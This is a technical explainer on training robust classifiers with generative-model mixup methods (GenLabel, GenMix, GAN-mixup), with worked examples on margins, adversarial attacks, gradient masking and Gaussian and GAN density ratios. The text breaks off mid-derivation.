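# Training robust classifiers on synthetic points mixed between classes by generative models

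## Classifiers, margins, attacks and mixup

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and adding synthetic examples to the training set often helps. One way to make them is to place new points between the classes and label each as partly one class and partly another. The simplest version, mixup, averages two training examples picked at random. A more elaborate version uses generative models, which learn what the examples of a class look like and can produce new ones, to place and label the points. This idea appeared in 2020 as GAN-mixup. *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) developed it into two methods, GenLabel, which keeps mixup's points and changes only their labels, and GenMix, which also uses the generative models to place the points. These methods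 aim to make classifiers more accurate and harder to fool on purpose.

### Probabilities, boundaries and margins

For an input $x$, a classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an example of class $y$, the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, which is close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain of the right class and large when it gives that class almost no probability. Some training points have a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes. If the label gives class $k$ probability $q_k$, the loss is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, which is lowest when the classifier's output equals the label.

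In a simple example, inputs have two coordinates and belong to one of two classes, red or blue. The classifier computes $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and gives blue the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is equivalent to softmax with two classes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two classes are equally likely, here the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 0$. A blue training example at $(1, 0.5)$ scores 5, so the classifier gives blue a probability of 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. A red training example at $(-2, -1)$ scores $-10$ and has an even lower loss.

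The distance from a point to this line is $|s|/5$, which is 1 for the blue example and 2 for the red. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, so here it is 1. A line halfway between the two examples would have a larger margin, about 1.68. The loss is a poor guide to the margin, because multiplying both weights by ten reduces the loss on the blue example to almost nothing without moving the line. As *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) explains, cross-entropy on ordinary labels is zero only when the output equals the label on every training example, so training can always lower the loss by pushing the scores up further, whether or not the boundary moves.

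### Attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes the classifier get it wrong. The size of the change can be measured by its L2 norm, which is its straight-line length, or its L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. The maximum size allowed, usually written $\varepsilon$, is called the radius of the attack.

The choice of distance measure matters even in two dimensions. In L2 distance, the closest boundary point to the blue example is $(0.4, -0.3)$, at a distance of 1. An attacker with an L-infinity limit can reach the boundary by lowering both coordinates by about 0.71. So at radius 0.9 this example is safe from every L2 attack but not from every L-infinity attack. The difference grows with the number of coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*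 that an L-infinity attacker can shift a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and this sum grows with the number of pixels while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate of their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack of a stated radius. It is only loosely tied to the margin, because the single worst-placed training example determines the margin, while robust accuracy counts test examples. The measured value is always an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack of that radius, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.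 At an L-infinity radius of 8/255 of the pixel range, the most robust model gets 75.28% robust accuracy, compared with 93.6% accuracy without attack. The best classifier with no defence gets 99.5% without attack.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, the direction in which each coordinate must move for the loss to rise, and moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

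$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

For a two-class linear classifier, no L-infinity attack of the same size does more damage than a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. But the loss of a deep network is curved, so one long step can overshoot points where the loss is higher.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead, and after each one moves the point back inside the allowed radius if it has left it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They built a defence on it too. Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to raise the classifier's loss, and they wrote it as

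$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the attack (PGD, in practice) and the outer minimum is the training.

The boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses only the predicted class, without gradients or probabilities. It starts from a misclassified input, often random noise, and takes random steps along the decision boundary while gradually moving towards the input under attack. It keeps a step only if the prediction is still wrong. On standard image networks, it found perturbations about as small as those from the best gradient attacks.

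AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. A test example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

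### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Many of those inflated figures come from gradient masking, in which the gradient is zero or random, or points the wrong way. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they fail even though a successful perturbation is close by.

In the two-dimensional example, after the weights go up tenfold, the blue example scores 50 and the probability of red is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of blue to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is exactly zero, and PGD started at this point never moves. The example would therefore appear safe at any radius, although the boundary is still at distance 1. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again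 without changing any of the classifier's decisions. The problem can also occur without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that ordinary networks trained on voting data were so confident that their gradients vanished under attack.

The best-known study of the problem is Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some had steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in a row that the gradient exploded or vanished. Using attacks designed to get around each kind of masking, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. They also listed signs of masking: a one-step attack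 beats a many-step one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, random search finds errors that PGD misses, or attacks still fail on some examples even with a huge radius.

AutoAttack catches much of this, but not all. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack but about 11% under an attack adapted to it (after they fixed a bug that had made their first attack too strong). Training on soft labels changes a classifier's confidence and therefore its gradients, so a good score against FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness for such methods. Sohn and colleagues chose the boundary attack for their tests for this reason.

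### Mixup and manifold intrusion

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of pairs. Take two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, with each label written as a list that has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. Then train on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha).$$

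The mixing coefficient $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls its distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every value is equally likely. A small $\alpha$ puts most draws near 0 or 1, so most points are nearly unmixed, and mixup approaches standard training as $\alpha$ goes to zero. A large $\alpha$ puts most draws near 1/2, so most points are nearly even blends.

Mixup works well on clean images. It cut one mid-sized network's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. Zhang and colleagues also called mixup models significantly more robust, but in their tests on ImageNet (a much larger photograph set, with 1,000 classes) the benefit depended on the attack. Under FGSM, the mixup model had an error of 75.2%, against 90.7% for standard training. Under a ten-step version of the same attack, the errors were 99.6% and 99.9%, so neither model was robust to it.

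Mixup only puts points on straight lines between training examples, so it can only push the boundary away along those lines, while an attacker may move an input in any direction. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) described a similar limit in their own method, *Manifold Mixup*, which mixes a network's internal activations instead of its inputs. They claimed that it moves the boundary away from the data in some directions, and warned readers not to mistake this for full robustness.

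Mixup's labels can also be wrong. If classes 1, 2 and 3 are centred at $-4$, $0$ and $4$ on a line, averaging an example at $-4$ with one at $4$ gives a point at $0$, in the middle of class 2. Mixup labels that point half class 1 and half class 3. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, called this manifold intrusion, which happens when a point mixed from two classes lands where a third class, or a conflicting example, lies. In their illustration, a handwritten "1" averaged with a "5" looks like an "8". No classifier can fit both the real 8s and the mixed point, so the fit gets worse. Their remedy was to learn which mixtures to avoid. One can also keep the point and correct its label, which requires knowing how probable each class is at that point.

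### Class densities and generators

The class-conditional density $p_c(x)$ measures how probable an input $x$ is among examples of class $c$. If $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the data, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input found at $x$ belongs to class $c$, called the posterior probability:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\pi_c\, p_c(x)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, p_k(x)}.$$

When the classes are balanced, all the $\pi$'s are equal and cancel, which leaves

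$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{\sum_k p_k(x)}.$$

The short formula can give the wrong posterior when the classes are imbalanced. If one of two classes is nine times as common as the other, the true posterior of the more common class is 0.9 where their densities are equal, but the short formula gives 0.5.

If each of the three classes on the line is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the density of class 2 at $x = 0$ is nearly 3,000 times that of either neighbour. The short formula therefore gives class 2 a probability of 0.9993 at that point, whereas mixup gave it zero.

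In practice a model has to estimate the densities, and its errors affect the labels more in some places than in others. Halfway between classes 1 and 2, at $x = -2$, the correct label is an even split. If the model estimates the standard deviation of class 2 as 1.5 instead of 1, the label at $x = 0$ hardly changes, but at $x = -2$ the probability of class 2 rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. The new points go in the region between classes, where there are fewest examples to correct the model, so their labels depend heavily on the shape that the model assumes. In Guo and colleagues' set-up, an input that is not a valid example of anything has no true label at all.

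The discussion below covers four kinds of class-conditional generator, a model that learns each class's distribution and can produce new examples of a chosen class. A Gaussian model fits one bell-shaped distribution to each class, using the mean and covariance of its examples. A kernel density estimate averages small bell curves centered on each training example, so it can fit irregularly shaped distributions. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator network to turn random numbers into examples, alongside a second network trained to tell those examples from real ones. It produces samples but gives no formula for $p_c(x)$. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples a little at a time, and makes new ones by starting from pure noise.

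People use such generators for three jobs when training a classifier. The most common is producing more examples of a class, each with that class's ordinary label, as in work that adds generated data to adversarial training. The second is placing points between classes by searching for inputs where the densities of two classes have a chosen ratio. The third is labelling points from any source, including mixup. GenMix both places and labels points, while GenLabel only labels them. A generator can be good at one job and bad at another. A GAN may produce convincing photographs but offer no direct way to compute the density ratio needed for a label. A Gaussian model gives that ratio exactly, but only for its own distribution, which may be very different from that of the photographs.

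## Finding points with a chosen class ratio using Gaussian class models

GenMix is easiest to follow with Gaussian class models, because the density has a formula and the points can be found with algebra. Sohn and colleagues describe the method in an appendix to the January 2022 preprint of *GenLabel* and call the Gaussian version GenMix+GM, for "Gaussian mixture". That term usually means several bell curves added together to describe one set of data, but here each class gets a single Gaussian, and only the classes together form a mixture.

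### The GenMix procedure

GenMix starts from a labelled training set and works as follows:

1. Fit a density $p_c(x)$ to the training examples of each class $c$.
2. Pick two different classes, $i$ and $j$, and a mixing coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
3. Find a point $x$ where class $j$ has a share $\lambda$ of the two classes' combined density, give or take a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. That is, $\left|\frac{p_j(x)}{p_i(x)+p_j(x)}-\lambda\right|\le\varepsilon$.
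4. Compute the density of every other class at $x$. If any of them is higher than the smaller of $p_i(x)$ and $p_j(x)$, discard $x$ and look for another point.
5. Give $x$ a soft label with probability $\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$ for class $i$, $\frac{p_j}{p_i+p_j}$ for class $j$, and zero for every other class.
6. Repeat until the pair has the required number of points, $n_{\text{aug}}$, and then do the same for the other pairs.
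7. Train the classifier on the real examples and the new points together, using cross-entropy and no attack.

A point that meets the condition in step 3 is called a ratio-controlled point. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the two classes are equally probable at that point, and it is called an equiprobable point.

The label comes from the densities at the point, so it stays correct under the model even when the search misses $\lambda$ slightly. The tolerance is a problem only when $\lambda$ is very close to 0 or 1. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, any point where class $j$ has at least 98% of the combined density qualifies, which normally includes the center of class $j$.

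The preprint is inconsistent about how $\lambda$ is chosen. In the text, it is drawn at random, while in the pseudocode it is a single input value used throughout. Sohn and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 in the toy examples, which puts every new point on the boundary between two of the fitted densities. Random values put points on both sides of that boundary, so they also affect how quickly the classifier's probability changes as an input crosses it. The pseudocode goes through each pair of classes in both orders, so a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.9 also produces points with a ratio of 0.1. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, each with its own $n_{\text{aug}}$ points.

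Step 4 guards against manifold intrusion. It is stricter when $\lambda$ is far from 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.9$, class $i$ has only a ninth of the density of class $j$, and the step rejects the point if any third class has a higher density there than class $i$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a point where all ten classes have the same density passes the check, and GenMix labels it half $i$ and half $j$, although each class has a posterior probability of only 0.1.

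For some pairs of classes, no point passes. In the previous section's example, three classes lie on a line with means at $-4$, $0$ and $4$ and a standard deviation of 1. Class 1 is at least as probable as class 2 only to the left of $-2$, and class 3 is at least as probable as class 2 only to the right of $2$. So there is no acceptable point between classes 1 and 3 for any $\lambda$, which is sensible because class 2 lies between them. But the pseudocode keeps searching until every pair has its $n_{\text{aug}}$ points, so it would never finish on this data. An implementation needs a rule for stopping the search on a pair. Sohn and colleagues presumably had one, because GenMix placed no points between two of the classes in their example with four Gaussian classes.

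### Solving the ratio condition

The condition $\frac{p_j}{p_i+p_j}=\lambda$ is the same as $\frac{p_j}{p_i}=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln p_j(x)-\ln p_i(x)=t,\qquad t=\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

So $t$ is zero for an equiprobable point, about 2.2 for $\lambda=0.9$ and about $-2.2$ for $\lambda=0.1$. No finite $t$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ of exactly 0 or 1, because a Gaussian density is never zero.

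A Gaussian has a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much each coordinate varies within the class and how the coordinates vary together. Its log-density is

$$\ln p_c(x)=-\tfrac12\ln|\Sigma_c|-\tfrac12(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(x-\mu_c)+\text{constant}.$$

The product in the middle is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the mean. In one dimension, it is the square of the number of standard deviations between them. Putting both log-densities into the condition and collecting terms gives

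$$\tfrac12x^\top(\Sigma_i^{-1}-\Sigma_j^{-1})x+(\Sigma_j^{-1}\mu_j-\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i)^\top x+k=t,$$

where $k$ gathers everything that does not depend on $x$:

$$k=\tfrac12\big(\mu_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i-\mu_j^\top\Sigma_j^{-1}\mu_j\big)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_i|}{|\Sigma_j|}.$$

This is the algebra of quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), an old classification method that fits one Gaussian to each class and picks the class with the highest posterior probability. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh and Crowley, 2019), the tutorial that the preprint cites for this step, derives the boundary between two classes as the set where $\pi_ip_i=\pi_jp_j$, where $\pi$ is again each class's share of the data. A point with ratio $\lambda$ satisfies that equation if $\pi_i=\lambda$ and $\pi_j=1-\lambda$. The points GenMix needs are therefore the QDA boundary for an imaginary data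 set in which class $i$ makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

Both papers contain misprints that affect implementation. Ghojogh and Crowley print the quadratic term with $(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)^{-1}$, but their derivation gives $\Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_2^{-1}$. For one-dimensional classes with variances of 0.01 and 0.09, the printed version is $-12.5$ and the correct one is about 88.9, so the sign is wrong too. The GenMix appendix puts a stray logarithm in front of the ratio when it restates the ratio condition for Gaussians. Read literally, that version turns a target of 0.5 into a share of about 0.61.

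When the two classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the quadratic terms cancel and the condition becomes

$$(\mu_j-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Big(x-\frac{\mu_i+\mu_j}{2}\Big)=t.$$

This describes a hyperplane, which is a point in one dimension, a line in two, and a plane in three. The equiprobable hyperplane, at $\lambda = 0.5$, passes through the midpoint between the means. Other values of $\lambda$ give parallel hyperplanes, shifted towards class $j$ if $\lambda$ is above 0.5 and towards class $i$ if it is below. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that Gaussian classes with equal covariance are sufficient but not necessary for a flat boundary. A flat boundary in real data therefore does not prove that the classes are Gaussian.

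The hyperplane need not be at right angles to the line joining the means. Suppose the means are one unit apart along the first coordinate, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The perpendicular to the boundary is then tilted by about 39 degrees from the line joining the means. The boundary is 0.5 from each mean along that line, but only 0.39 away by the shortest route, which an attacker with an L2 limit would take.

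When the covariance matrices differ, the solutions form a quadric, which is a curve or surface defined by a quadratic equation, such as an ellipse or hyperbola. If class $i$ is more tightly packed than class $j$ in every direction, the quadric is closed, like an ellipse, and class $j$ is more probable relative to class $i$ outside it than on it. If class $i$ is tighter in some directions and looser in others, the quadric typically extends to infinity.

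All of this depends on the estimated covariance, and GenMix+GM uses the plain sample covariance of each class. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this is a poor estimate when there are few examples compared with the number of features. When a class has no more examples than features, the matrix has no inverse, so the density can't be computed. This happens with a class of 500 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, but this also moves the surface where GenMix looks for points.

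For colour photographs, Sohn and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to a neural network's internal features instead of the pixels. They found an equiprobable point in feature space and then searched for an image whose features were as close to it as possible. This requires a network whose features largely determine the image, and they used an existing robust network. This version of GenMix therefore needs some robust training before it can generate any points.

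### How GenLabel labels mixup's points

GenLabel takes a mixup point $\tilde{x}$, computes the density of every class there, and sets the label to

$$y^{\text{gen}}_c=\frac{p_c(\tilde{x})}{\sum_k p_k(\tilde{x})}.$$

This is the posterior formula for balanced classes. It equals the softmax of the log-densities, which is safer to compute. Far from the data, the densities can all round to zero, making the fraction zero divided by zero, but the log-densities are still ordinary numbers.

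Because the class models may be wrong, GenLabel can blend its label with mixup's label $\tilde{y}$, using a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma\,y^{\text{gen}}+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde{y}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is plain mixup. The pseudocode takes a weighted sum of two losses, one for each label, which equals the loss on the weighted average of the two labels because cross-entropy is linear in the label. For small tabular datasets, Sohn and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation from six values between 0 and 1. For images they used only 0.05 to 0.15, so at least 85% of the label came from mixup.

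With two classes and $\gamma=1$, GenLabel and GenMix would give any particular point the same label, since both use the ratio of the same two densities. They differ in which points they use. GenLabel uses the points that mixup produces, and when the classes are widely separated, one class is overwhelmingly more probable at most of these points. GenMix chooses points where the ratio has a value picked in advance.

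With more classes, the labels also differ, because GenLabel spreads probability over all the classes. It can therefore keep a point that lands in a third class and label it to match. In the three-class example, it labels the average of examples at $-4$ and $4$ almost entirely class 2, whereas GenMix would discard that point. In the same preprint, Sohn and colleagues object to earlier methods that avoid intruding points, arguing that a properly relabelled point could still be useful. The same objection applies to GenMix's filter.

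GenLabel can also repair the conflicts that arise when mixup averages two examples of the same class. If class 0 forms a ring around class 1, the average of two examples on opposite sides of the ring lies in the middle of class 1. Mixup labels this point class 0, while a reasonable density model assigns it to class 1. GenMix never creates these conflicts because it only mixes pairs of different classes.

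Finally, GenMix adds its points to the original training set, whose examples keep their ordinary labels. GenLabel, like mixup, trains only on mixed points.

### A worked example with equal spread

Suppose inputs have one coordinate, class 0 has mean 0, class 1 has mean 1, and both have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2. The hyperplane formula reduces to

$$x=0.5+\sigma^2t=0.5+0.04\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda},$$

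where $\lambda$ is the share of class 1. For $\lambda=0.9$, GenMix places its point at about 0.588 and labels it 0.9. If mixup averages an example at 0 and one at 1, with a weight of 0.9 on the second, the point is at 0.9, also with a label of 0.9. GenLabel leaves the point at 0.9 and changes the label to about 0.99995. The table gives the same comparison for other values of $\lambda$, with every label written as the probability of class 1.

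| $\lambda$ | Mixup's point | Mixup's label | GenLabel's label for that point | GenMix's point | GenMix's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.412 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.466 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.993 | 0.534 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99995 | 0.588 | 0.9 |

Mixup's labels rise linearly from one class to the other, while GenLabel's follow an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-(x-0.5)/\sigma^2})$, which Sohn and colleagues derive for this set-up. GenMix's points lie on the same curve but cluster on its steep part. If every $\lambda$ is equally likely, 80% of GenMix's points fall between $x = 0.41$ and $x = 0.59$, compared with about 18% of mixup's.

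Real training examples are rarely exactly at the class means, so when mixup averages one random example from each class with $\lambda=0.5$, the result varies around the midpoint with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Mixup labels all these points 0.5, but at 0.64, one standard deviation to the right of the midpoint, GenLabel gives class 1 a probability of about 0.97. GenMix puts its equiprobable point at the midpoint, 0.5, regardless of which examples are drawn.

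The formula also implies two problems. The first arises when each class is tightly clustered, because $\sigma^2$ is then tiny and every ratio-controlled point is almost at the midpoint. With $\sigma=0.1$, the points for $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.9$ are only 0.044 apart, so a classifier that fits both labels must be very steep. A linear classifier that matched them exactly would have a score of 50 at the mean of class 1. In the earlier example of gradient masking, 32-bit arithmetic produced a gradient of exactly zero at this score. Soft labels on the boundary therefore do not by themselves stop a classifier from becoming extremely confident about the real examples.

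Heavily overlapping classes cause the opposite problem. A mixed point in GenMix may then lie outside the interval between the class means. With $\sigma=1$, for example, the point for $\lambda=0.9$ is at 2.7, far beyond the mean of class 1, because the densities between the means are too similar for their ratio to get close to nine to one.

Class imbalance also shifts the correct position. If class 1 is nine times as common as class 0 and $\sigma=0.2$, the two classes are equally likely at about 0.41, but GenMix still puts its half-and-half point at 0.5.

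### Unequal spread and points far from the data

Now keep the means at 0 and 1 but give class 0 a standard deviation of 0.1 and class 1 a standard deviation of 0.3. The condition for an equiprobable point is

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}+\frac{x^2}{2(0.1)^2}-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2(0.3)^2}=0,$$

which simplifies to $44.4x^2+11.1x-6.65=0$. It has two solutions, at about 0.28 and $-0.53$.

The solution at 0.28 is between the means and closer to the tighter class. The other, at $-0.53$, is on the far side of class 0. It exists because the density of a narrow Gaussian falls off faster than that of a wide one, so the wide class is more probable far enough out in any direction. This point is more than five standard deviations from both means, and fewer than one in a million examples of either class would lie that far to the left. Both densities are about 26,000 times lower there than at 0.28. But the ratio is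 exactly one half at both points and there is no third class to trigger the filter, so GenMix would accept either point with the same label.

Ghojogh and Crowley's one-dimensional introduction assumes a single crossing between the two means, which is safe only when the variances are equal. Sometimes neither crossing lies between the means. For example, if the mean of class 1 moves from 1 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the equiprobable points are at about $-0.17$ and $0.15$.

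Fitting the point at $-0.53$ adds almost nothing to test accuracy and can make a classifier easier to attack. If the Gaussian model is right, the point's label is correct and the best possible classifier would switch to class 1 there, but hardly any test examples lie that far out. A classifier with a single threshold at 0.28 assigns everything to the left of it to class 0, so no attacker can fool it by moving a class 0 example further left. A classifier that also fits the point at $-0.53$ has a second boundary on that side, which an attacker could push examples across. A linear classifier cannot fit both points along with the real class 0 examples between them, so the extra point only pulls the fit away from where it should be.

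Unequal spread can also mean that no input has exactly the target share. The lowest share of class 1 is about 0.0006, at $x=-0.125$. A target of $\lambda=0.0001$ therefore has no exact solution, although a loose enough tolerance would accept nearby values.

A wrong assumption about spread can cause larger errors than either of these. If someone fits a shared standard deviation of 0.2 to these classes, GenMix puts its equiprobable point at 0.5 and labels it half and half. Under the true distributions, class 1 has more than 99.99% of the combined density at that point. GenLabel would give an equally wrong label to a mixup point there, but a small $\gamma$ can limit the effect, while GenMix has no such setting.

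In two or more dimensions there are usually infinitely many solutions. If both classes have a spread of 0.2 in every direction and their means are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the equiprobable points are all those whose first coordinate is 0.5, so $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,1000)$ are equally good solutions. With spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, the solutions form a circle of radius 0.44 around $(-0.125,0)$. The circle is bounded, but about half of it is on the side of class 0 facing away from class 1. The intrusion filter offers little protection against such distant or misplaced points, because it only compares the densities of different classes with one another and sets no minimum density.

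The preprint refers to "the closed-form solution" from QDA, but QDA gives an equation for the whole surface, and Sohn and colleagues do not explain how GenMix+GM picks points on it. Their plots show the chosen points lying where they should. Several rules would satisfy the algorithm as written. One could use only the line between the two means, which gives a single point per pair of classes and value of $\lambda$ when the covariances are equal. One could also look for the solution closest to a given training example, which resembles an attack, or reject points below a minimum density.

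If the covariances are equal, another option is to slide a real data point parallel to the line between the means until it has the chosen class ratio. In the two-dimensional example with equal spread, a class 0 point at $(-0.1,0.3)$ would slide to $(0.588,0.3)$ for $\lambda=0.9$. The new points would vary as much as the real data in every direction except the one that separates the classes. Points on the line between the means would determine the boundary only where it crosses that line.

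## Finding such points with a conditional GAN

A GAN can model classes that a single Gaussian can't, such as a class shaped like a ring or a crescent, or a class of photographs. This line of work began with GANs. In *GAN-mixup*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sohn, Moon and colleagues (2020) proposed adding training points equally far from the manifolds of different classes. A class manifold is the set of inputs that a generator can produce for one class. They used a conditional GAN, which takes the class as an extra input, so one generator can serve all the classes. They reasoned that equidistant points would give the decision boundary a margin on both sides, and so improve accuracy and robustness.

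According to the abstract, the resulting models resisted white-box attacks, which can use the classifier's gradients, and black-box attacks, which can't. They also generalized better than existing methods on synthetic and real data. These claims are hard to assess because the abstract names no attack and gives no radius or accuracy figure, and the entry in the archive of KAIST, a South Korean university, has no paper attached.

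The later GenLabel preprint by Sohn and colleagues describes the method more clearly, in a version called GenMix+GAN. This version keeps the GenMix loop and intrusion filter but replaces each class's density with a distance.

### Why a GAN gives no density

A GAN's generator turns a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, into an example $G(z,c)$ of class $c$. The code is usually much shorter than the example. For example, if the code is a single number and examples have two coordinates, the outputs trace a curve as the code varies. A curve has no area, so the density is infinite on the curve and zero everywhere else. At most points between two classes, both classes' densities are zero, so their ratio is undefined where GenMix needs it. The GAN's second network doesn't help, because if the generator is perfect, that network can't distinguish real examples from generated ones better than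 chance.

To get around this, Sohn and colleagues assume that a real example is a generator output plus a little Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction. An input is then probable under class $c$ if the generator often produces something close to it. With $n$ random codes $z_1,\dots,z_n$, they approximate the density as

$$p_c(x)\approx\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\big(-d(x,G(z_m,c))\big),$$

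where $d$ is a distance. They then keep only the largest term, which comes from the output closest to $x$, and drop the constant. This leaves

$$p_c(x)\;\to\;\exp\big(-d(x,\mathcal M_c)\big),$$

where $\mathcal M_c$ is the manifold of class $c$ and $d(x,\mathcal M_c)$ is the distance from $x$ to its nearest member.

Keeping only the largest term discards information about how common the nearby outputs are. Suppose half of class $j$'s outputs lie close to $x$, but only one in a thousand of class $i$'s do, at about the same distance. The full sum would be about 500 times larger for class $j$, but the nearest distances would be about equal.

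Gaussian noise should also give the squared distance divided by twice the noise variance, not the plain distance. The choice affects where the points go. If each class is a single point in the plane, squared distances put the ratio-controlled points on straight lines, as Gaussians with equal covariance do. Plain distances put them on hyperbolas, since the distances from any point on a hyperbola to two fixed points differ by a constant. For $\lambda=0.5$, both versions give the same line halfway between the classes.

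### Inverting the generator

To measure $d(x,\mathcal M_c)$, one has to find the code whose output is closest to $x$:

$$\min_z\; d\big(x,G(z,c)\big).$$

This process, called GAN inversion, usually starts from a random code, computes how the distance changes as each number in the code changes, and adjusts the code by gradient descent. The final output is the projection of $x$ onto the manifold, written $m_c$.

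Gradient descent may stop at an output that isn't the closest to $x$. Suppose a class forms an ellipse that extends 2 units to either side of the origin and 1 unit above and below it, and $x$ is at $(0,0.1)$. The nearest point of the ellipse is $(0,1)$, at distance 0.9. A search that starts on the lower half will stop at $(0,-1)$, at distance 1.1, because every small move along the ellipse from there increases the distance. Running the search from several codes and keeping the best result makes this less likely.

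A failed inversion always overestimates the distance, so it makes the class look less probable than it should. Equal errors for two classes cancel in the ratio, but otherwise the absolute difference between them changes the label. When both true distances are 20, a 5% error for one class adds 1 to its distance and changes an even label to about 73% and 27%.

Another problem is that Sohn and colleagues define the manifold over all possible codes, however improbable. If each class were a one-dimensional Gaussian, a perfect generator would compute $\mu+\sigma z$, and the code $(x-\mu)/\sigma$ would produce any $x$ exactly. Each class's manifold would then be the entire line, so every distance would be zero and every input would get an even label. The distance is informative only if the manifold leaves part of the input space uncovered.

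Limiting the codes to a plausible range fixes this example, which uses the earlier classes with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.3. With codes between $-2$ and $2$, which include about 95% of random draws, class 0 covers the interval from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ and class 1 covers the interval from $0.4$ to $1.6$. The only equidistant point is 0.3, close to the Gaussian solution at 0.28. The unwanted solution at $-0.53$ disappears because class 0 is nearer everywhere to the left of 0.3.

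### From the class ratio to a difference in distance

Write $d_i$ and $d_j$ for the distances from $x$ to the two manifolds. Putting the exponentials into GenMix's ratio condition gives

$$\lambda=\frac{e^{-d_j}}{e^{-d_i}+e^{-d_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{d_j-d_i}}.$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

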